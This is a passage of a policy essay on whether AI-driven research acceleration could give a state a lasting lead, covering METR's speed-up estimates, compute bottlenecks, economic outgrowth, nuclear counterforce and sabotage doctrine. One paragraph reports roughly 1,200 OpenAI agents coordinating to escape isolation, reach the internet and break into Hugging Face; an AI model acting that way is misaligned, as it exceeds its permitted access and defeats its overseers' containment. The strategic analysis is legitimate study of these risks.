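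The best evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

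By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

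Some of the recent acceleration has other causes. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks something other than AI assistance contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Even if AI assistance caused all of it, this would show that AI speeds up research, but λx would still be unknown. λx is positive only if being ahead speeds up the leader more than the follower. Chinese laboratories can also use AI agents, including their own, and the lags in months have stayed fairly steady through 2026. A tiered regime would change this by forbidding excluded states from using any agents for frontier research, so only the leaders would benefit from whatever acceleration AI produces.

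### Compute and experiments as bottlenecks

An AI system can propose a thousand ways to train a better model in an afternoon, but someone still has to test them, and tests use chips. This is the main reason to doubt that faster research work means equally fast progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

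rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. If C stays the same, L has to rise about 3.5 times to double the rate of progress.

Estimates of how much faster people would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast. Anthropic had suggested that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it was then seeing, which Redwood reads as roughly a fortyfold speed-up.

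Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli's correction seems right, but it should reassure a follower only a little. If revenue from AI pays for the extra chips, the chips are part of the feedback too, which is roughly RAND's hardware loop.

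The same formula helps show what an intelligence explosion would require. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, S, but each advance makes the next one harder to find, which multiplies the rate of progress by S^−b. With fixed compute, the rate of progress then varies as S^(0.55 − b). If b is less than 0.55, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If b is greater than 0.55, progress slows again, even if AI does all the research.

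Nobody has a reliable value for b. Epoch AI warns that relaxing certain statistical assumptions could change some estimates of past software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from techniques that help mainly at large scale. If so, automated researchers would gain less from ideas alone than the term "software progress" implies.

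Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Chip production may also start to hold back the leaders. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories' compute use has grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they started with a small share of it, and that this cannot continue once they use most of it.

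A compute bottleneck makes an explosion less likely, but it also makes the leaders' position depend on chips, which a treaty can restrict more easily than software. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the compute with the same labour gives 2.8 times the rate of progress. If AI agents did all the research, the number of agents a laboratory could run would depend on its chips, and ten times the compute would give ten times the rate of progress. The more research AI does, the less a follower's own scientists can make up for a lack of chips.

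### Recognising the point in time

RAND advises followers to watch for signs that a lead has started to feed on itself, and to act early. Such signs are hard to spot even for evaluators with access to a leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under a factor of two, and that the private report called a higher figure plausible.

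In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. An excluded state would have to make the same judgement early enough for its response to make a difference, probably with less information than METR had.

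## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

RAND's two blocs do not trade with each other, and the leader usually pulls ahead because its AI improves itself. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, considers whether a country could pull ahead through economic growth alone while countries trade with each other. A country that did so might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. Davidson calls the argument speculative and leaves out the possibility of other countries using force to stop the leader.

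### Growth that speeds up with size

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today and both grow at 2% a year, it will still be eight times the size in 2100.

Davidson expects AGI, together with robots that can do physical work, to change this. A country cannot spend its income on making more adult workers next year, but it could spend it on more chips and robots. These would do more work, which would produce more income to spend on chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. A simple formula for this is

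Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k at 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the gap develops like this:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

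The follower almost doubles its output in 49 years, but its share of the total falls from a third to under 2%. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so the formula must stop applying before then.

The follower stays 50 years behind the leader, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, and would catch up if the leader's growth stopped at some ceiling. A country that outgrows the world in this way can therefore gain an enormous lead that is still temporary.

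### Trade and the need for a majority

The formula treats each country as self-contained. But if countries trade, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that to outgrow the rest, a leader or its bloc must start with more than half of world output.

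Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be 72%. The analogy is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, began from almost nothing and left it far short of half. Davidson's other route to a majority is an alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which together produce 50.5% of world output on Davidson's figures. They would lose that majority if any one of them left, and their share is well below half when adjusted for price differences between countries.

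If the United States and China were the only leaders in a tiered regime, they would start with about 45% of world output. The excluded states' majority might not protect them, because the 50% rule assumes that everyone has the same AI, and excluded states would probably have a lower k. The leaders would pull ahead if their k were more than about 1.2 times that of the excluded states.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on specialised firms in many countries. Davidson replies that even if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it to get better terms.

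This reply assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else 40. If the leader's output falls to a third and the others' only to a half, both sides are left with 20. Foreign suppliers of things the leader cannot replace, such as ASML's chip-printing machines, might be able to impose a loss like that. But the leader would then have a reason to build its own versions, as *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* points out.

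### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that the gains from AI would spread to other countries. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. For example, an American system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which could then build the next generation of robots in Germany.

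Each such sale would make the American seller richer, but it would also help Germany learn to make the technology itself. The seller has no reason to care how that affects America's lead. To protect that lead, the American government would have to ban the sale or charge Germany for what it learned, and a ban would make Americans poorer in the short run.

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. He argued in 2019 that leaks would not speed up as much as research. In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, he added that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no person would then know the important secrets and no human spy could join the research team. Followers could still buy a product and take it apart, but human engineers might need months or years to copy it, and by then it would be obsolete.

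Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought that most diffusion came from sales and publications. He also asked why AI would speed up inventing more than copying, since the copier starts with extra clues. They had different followers in mind. Davidson assumed that followers would also have powerful AI, whether their own or rented, while Kokotajlo was thinking of a period of months or years in which only one country had superintelligence.

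Davidson then conceded that in a very fast intelligence explosion, German companies using Chinese AI that was six months behind might well copy too slowly. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he thought the companies could still catch up if AI software stopped improving while the build-up of robots and factories had years to go. Kokotajlo expected the software improvements and the build-up to overlap, and thought that a leader would find ways to slow its rivals down before they caught up.

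Kokotajlo is probably too confident that a leader could easily stop its AI systems from leaking. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were not passing secrets to a rival, but if a company cannot keep its agents off the internet, it cannot be sure they won't leak its secrets.

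A tiered regime would make Kokotajlo's assumption about followers more realistic, because excluded states could not build frontier AI to help them copy the leaders and might not be able to rent it.

### Whether the winners would stay together

Davidson's last objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

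Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could keep the winners united, and that the problem hardly arises if the winner is a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. Neither answer works for a treaty led by the United States and China. China, with about 20% of world output, would have reason to fear being outgrown next, so it might want to keep trading with excluded states, which would help them keep up.

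### What a treaty would add

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would normally do this, because its companies would lose sales and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies in order to dominate them. He thinks it more likely that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI to control the economy, or that the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

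Under a tiered regime, governments could make much of the effort for a different reason. A government that would never block sales to friendly democracies for the sake of dominance might block them to prevent a catastrophe. The treaty would bind all the leading states, so no company would lose the forbidden sales to a competitor in another leading state.

How closely a restriction matched the conditions in Davidson's argument would depend on what it covered. If it restricted only the training of frontier models, companies could still sell robots, drugs and machinery designed with those models, and buyers could study these products. A ban on remote use of the models, or on exporting advanced products made with them, would come much closer to Davidson's conditions.

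A treaty could also give the leading states time to outgrow the rest. Davidson considers a company that owns $1 trillion of machinery and buildings and would have to double its holdings nine times to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. To do this before rivals nine months behind in AI caught up, it would have to double its holdings every month, which Davidson would bet against in the period just after AGI. He estimates about one doubling a year for that period, so the company would need about nine years, assuming the rest of the world's holdings hardly grew. No AI company today has a nine-year lead, but a treaty could last that long.

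### Resources that nobody owns yet

Davidson makes a separate argument about unclaimed resources, most of which are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would dwarf any economy on Earth.

Suppose a country has grown to 90% of world output because its technology is better. If it stays on Earth, it eventually reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others catch up, and its share falls. But if it takes 90% of the solar system's resources before they catch up, its lead no longer depends on staying ahead in research, because the others would have only a tenth of the energy and materials even with equal technology.

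Claiming resources in space could make an existing lead permanent, but it would not necessarily create one. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of them, and the shares would stay as they were. A small lead would become a large one only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

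International law gives countries that fall behind some protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space. Governments disagree about whether companies may keep what they extract there, and American law has allowed it since 2015. The treaty might not do much to restrain a country with 90% of the world's output. For an excluded state, reaching the AI frontier 20 years late may therefore be bearable if the resources in space are still unclaimed, but useless if others have already taken them.

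### Why many economists doubt that growth will explode

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates imply a boost of about 0.12% a year. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, but only the first benefits from AI and the second grows at 2% a year. After 20 years, the first country's economy would be about 128 times the size of the second's on Aschenbrenner's forecast, and 2.4% larger on Acemoglu's.

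The history of computing suggests caution about how much AI could speed up a country's growth. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this kind of result to "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back everything else. People still have to decide what to calculate, for example, even though computers can do the calculation almost instantly.

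Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Software is about 2% of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Half of all the work people are paid for makes up about a third of the economy, and automating it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

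Their forecasts depend on whether some tasks will always need people. With σ at 0.3, automating all but 5% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall back to the slow rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks can never be automated.

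These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halved the rate of automation in ChatGPT's answers, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The 69 economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were similarly cautious. They gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI running businesses as well as a good chief executive. Even in that case, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1 to 7%. Their reasons included ageing populations, the years it takes to build power plants, and the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. If a leader grew at 3.5% a year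 and a follower at 2.5%, the leader would need about 70 years to double its size relative to the follower.

The survey ended in February 2026, and the economists may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their middle scenario for 2030 had AI completing coding tasks that take a person five working days. In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, already more than half of that. But even if AI improves faster than they expected, their doubts about power plants and slow adoption would remain.

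Other economists think explosive growth is possible without automating everything. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to unlimited growth within six years. Better technology speeds up research in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. If these effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, growth keeps accelerating. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model as long as automation spreads fast enough. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might not raise growth dramatically, but that fully automating production would, even without automated research, because machines could build more machines.

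Jones and Tonetti's model also allows explosive growth once the last weak links are gone, and much of the disagreement is about how soon that will happen. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last weak link will be human checking of AI's work, which could hold back an economy even if AI did 99% of everything else. A leading country could remove that weak link by checking less, if it accepted the risk.

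A country that trails in AI could fall far behind economically even without an explosion. If only the United States got the 3.6-fold gain in output from automating 95% of tasks, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 55%. Other countries could make the same gain once they had the same AI, so the gap would last as long as a treaty or a shortage of chips kept them from getting it.

GDP may also be the wrong measure of whether one country is outgrowing another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes economic growth from physical expansion in factories, infrastructure and manufactured goods. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten and caring for a patient with dementia. A shortage of people to do these jobs could hold down GDP without stopping a country from building robots, power stations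 and drones. Their examples also include rewiring a building, and a shortage of people to do that would slow factory construction too, until robots learned to do it.

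## From an AI lead to military superiority

A country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's could afford more drones and missiles than all other countries combined, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still limit how it could use them. Before 1945, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemies', and so largely on its wealth. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke this link, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

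North Korea shows how strong the effect is. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a richer one. On this view, even the hundredfold income gap in RAND's simulations would not let a leader conquer a follower that could retaliate.

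A nuclear deterrent protects a state from conquest, but not from being shut out of trade or technology. North Korea, for example, is safe from invasion but poor and cut off from most trade. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over access to AI models, so the leading states could keep a nuclear-armed state away from the frontier for decades. But it would be very dangerous for them to use force if that state left the treaty and built its own AI, so a secure deterrent keeps open the option of leaving and trying to catch up.

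### What a leader would have to do

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who has written on the subject with Winter-Levy, names three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. The leader could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. A real attempt would probably combine all three.

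RAND researchers warned in 2018 that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040, as Army Technology reported. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes how a state with an AI lead might do this by the mid-2030s. Most of the technologies it would need already exist in some form, but have been too expensive to build at the required scale.

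Submarines are the hardest targets to find. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake that radar satellites sometimes detect, and satellite lasers might detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both methods give only glimpses, so Pimpale would use underwater drones to keep track of each submarine. The radar satellites could also look for the missiles that Russia and China carry on trucks.

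Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their truck-borne missiles in garrisons and only a few of their submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, but the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch.

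### The price of interception

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. It has always had a bad cost-exchange ratio, meaning that the defender must spend more than a dollar to cancel out each dollar the attacker spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, so a follower can add missiles more cheaply than a leader can stop them. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the leader would have the advantage.

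This requires AI to automate most of the intellectual work in designing and producing weapons, and that automation to cut total costs enough to change the ratio. On the first condition, Pimpale argues that AI has improved at similar rates in many fields, but accepts that it is still much worse at engineering than at programming. On the second, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and 31 to 51% on production and launches.

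These accounts support a smaller saving than the illustration needs. If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by 70 to 80%. Some of that is plausible, since a device that helps a satellite work out its orientation can cost over $100,000 when its parts cost a few thousand. But cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. The article predicts a reduction of about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's.

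The ratio also depends on how many interceptors each missile requires and on whether the follower has AI too. It can be written as

R = n × (I / a) ÷ (M / b),

where n is the number of interceptors the leader must buy for each missile, I and M are the present costs of an interceptor and a missile, and a and b are the factors by which AI cuts the leader's and the follower's costs. The leader wins the spending contest if R is below 1. With Pimpale's prices and one interceptor per missile, R starts at 10. It falls to 1 if only the leader's costs fall tenfold, but stays at 10 if both sides' costs fall equally.

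For interceptors in orbit, n is far above 1, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield like Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence, would cost $1.19 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the shield's 7,800 space interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, or one for every 780 interceptors. The interceptors account for more than 60% of the total cost, or over $90 million each. *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the American Physical Society, of 1,600 or more interceptors for each modern missile.

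A missile shield on the scale of Golden Dome would probably fail against an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower purpose than stopping such an attack. But if the leading state struck first, its shield would only have to stop the missiles that survived.

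Pimpale imagines about 100,000 space interceptors for this. If AI cut the cost per interceptor to a tenth of the budget office's estimate, they would cost about $46 billion a year over 20 years, which the American defence budget could cover. If coverage grew in proportion to their number, they could engage roughly 60 to 130 missiles at once. In theory, that is more than enough for the 16 missiles on one surviving Russian submarine.

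For comparison, the United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could target 11 missiles and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming each shot succeeds or fails independently. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for a shield that only has to stop the missiles left after a first strike than for one that has to stop a full attack.

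### Why a first strike might still fail

Sceptics mainly argue that everything would have to work at once, the first time. If five submarines are at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of sinking each, the chance that at least one survives is about 23%. With a 99% chance of sinking each, it falls to about 5%. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The leading state would not know these probabilities either. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could estimate them reliably, because the attack involves thousands of steps that no one can rehearse under real conditions. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would risk the country's survival on it.

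Submarines are also hard to detect because seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Navies listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A follower could keep its submarines in protected waters near home and play recordings of submarine noise elsewhere as decoys. Fearon mentions a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, out of reach of foreign navies.

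On land, a follower could use tunnels, dummy trucks and netting over roads. Winter-Levy points out that many such measures need no advanced technology. States that a treaty excluded from frontier AI could therefore still use them.

AI could also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist of RAND argues that it may work as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also thinks that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy does not go that far, and a leader with good missile defences might not need a perfect picture.

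Cutting off the rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. AI models have broken into hardened test networks, so a cyberattack might at least delay retaliation. But nuclear networks are partly isolated from the internet, and testing malware on them could trigger the war the attacker was preparing for.

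Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small weapons into the leading state's territory in advance.

The sceptics make a strong case that no leader could be certain of disarming Russia or China. It is more debatable whether a leader would need certainty. Winter-Levy describes a split between academics, most of whom think that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, and American policymakers, who have long seen a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader that thinks like the policymakers might take more risks in a crisis, and its threats would be easier to believe.

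### Whether the follower would have time to adapt

Military superiority depends largely on whether the leader's capabilities improve faster than the follower can protect its weapons. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), gives an example in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Navies would then face advances every decade that would otherwise have taken a century, while the United States is building twelve missile submarines that it expects to use for decades.

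Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to build what it needed. A follower about seven months behind would have the same AI for most of that time and could use it to cut the cost of its own countermeasures. A tiered regime could prevent this. But Pimpale's scenario assumes AI that falls short of superintelligence but can do most routine office work and programming, so a treaty that let excluded states use such AI would do much less damage to their deterrents.

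A follower could see thousands of new satellites and respond, but it might not notice if the leader got better at analysing intelligence it already collected. Winter-Levy thinks a very fast AI takeoff would make this danger worse. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines, which was unusually good for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, is a partial precedent. In the 1980s the Navy could track almost all of the Soviet missile submarines, according to Pimpale. Winter-Levy says that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, but that the American advantage was never great enough for a splendid first strike.

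To make such a gap permanent, the leader would have to attack, or threaten to attack unless its rival disarmed, before the rival could adapt.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had an opportunity of this sort from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its arsenal was very small at first. According to declassified US government figures, it had two weapons at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1948 only about 30 of its bombers could carry them.

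In 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. So the United States probably could not have made its lead permanent by force for most of its nuclear monopoly.

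American leaders also chose not to try. Winter-Levy says they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union.

The United States did try diplomacy. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected these terms and continued its own programme.

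The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly on 29 August 1949 by testing a bomb closely based on an American design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. It also had capable physicists of its own, forced labour, and uranium from Eastern Europe. The CIA had estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, so American leaders did not know how soon their monopoly would end.

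The American nuclear monopoly shows that being the only state with a revolutionary weapon does not guarantee the ability to dominate. It is weaker evidence about intent, because leaders who could not have won without heavy losses had an obvious reason for restraint. The early 1950s are a better test of intent. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had few ways of striking back at American territory. Pimpale describes this period as a brief window in which the United States could have disarmed its rival, but it did not attack.

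That is reassuring about one country's leaders in one decade, but a follower had no control over their restraint. The expected death toll, one reason for that restraint, may also be falling. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a strike more acceptable to the leading state's public.

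### States without nuclear weapons

Nearly all of this concerns the nine states that have nuclear weapons. If the United States and China led a tiered regime, the other seven would be excluded, and they would not be equally safe. Britain's deterrent relies entirely on submarines, and often only one is on patrol, so an attacker would have far less to find than in a strike on Russia.

The other excluded states have no nuclear deterrent of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that would let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Their examples include advanced drones, and cyberweapons that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Fearon, who expects AI to give little power over nuclear states, accepts that it could help a country take territory from a non-nuclear one, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.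 He guesses that AI would favour defenders once several states had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. But an excluded state could not count on having the AI it would need for that defence.

In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that everyone is in danger if AGI undermines it. The first claim holds only between nuclear states. A leading state could dominate most countries without threatening anyone's second-strike capability.

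Some of these countries rely on American nuclear protection, but the United States could withdraw it, and it does not protect them from the United States itself. A tiered AI regime would therefore give them a new reason to want their own nuclear weapons, which would further strain the NPT.

### Sabotage as a further remedy

A follower could also try to stop the leader's AI project before it produced a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals can deter a bid for dominance by threatening to do this. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, though they do not intend it to last for decades.

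Under their proposal, a rival would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then covertly degrading training runs or tampering with a model. If that failed, it could openly hack data centres or their power supplies, and then bomb them. The leader would struggle to protect its data centres, because those above ground cannot withstand modern missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

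To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke each step, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

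Unlike withdrawal, catch-up and renegotiation, sabotage holds the leader back instead of helping the follower advance. Very few states could use it, because they would need excellent hackers or long-range missiles, as well as a way to deter retaliation. Among the states that an American and Chinese regime would exclude, Russia probably comes closest to meeting these requirements. Brazil and Kenya could not credibly threaten an American data centre.

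The threat also has to come early. Pimpale warns that by the time the lead is large, the leader will already have trained the AI that matters. In RAND's simulations, even strong attempts to deny the leader chips and data centres usually failed once its AI was improving itself.

A government would find sabotage hardest to justify early on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that policymakers would take superintelligence seriously enough to attack, or that cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, unless an intelligence explosion was plainly under way, and by then it might be too late. An AI project has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data,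 could not say with confidence how fast the company's research was speeding up.

Followers may also prefer not to damage a project they hope to copy. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests, in another chapter of the collection that includes Fearon's, that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then steal what it could and try to make better use of the technology.

Leading states may not agree to stay vulnerable either. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to discourage attacks on it. If that worked, rivals would have less reason to start a war over AI, but followers would lose the ability to threaten sabotage.

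## Surveillance and the protection of a lead

A leading state that can neither outgrow its rivals nor disarm them might still keep its lead if it can detect and stop each challenge early. AI could help by making it much easier to spy on foreign research, payments and diplomacy. The inspections that a tiered regime needs could also give the leaders more information about excluded states than those states get about the leaders. At home, AI could make a leading government less dependent on officials, soldiers and workers, who have ended many regimes by refusing to cooperate.

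### Spotting a challenge early

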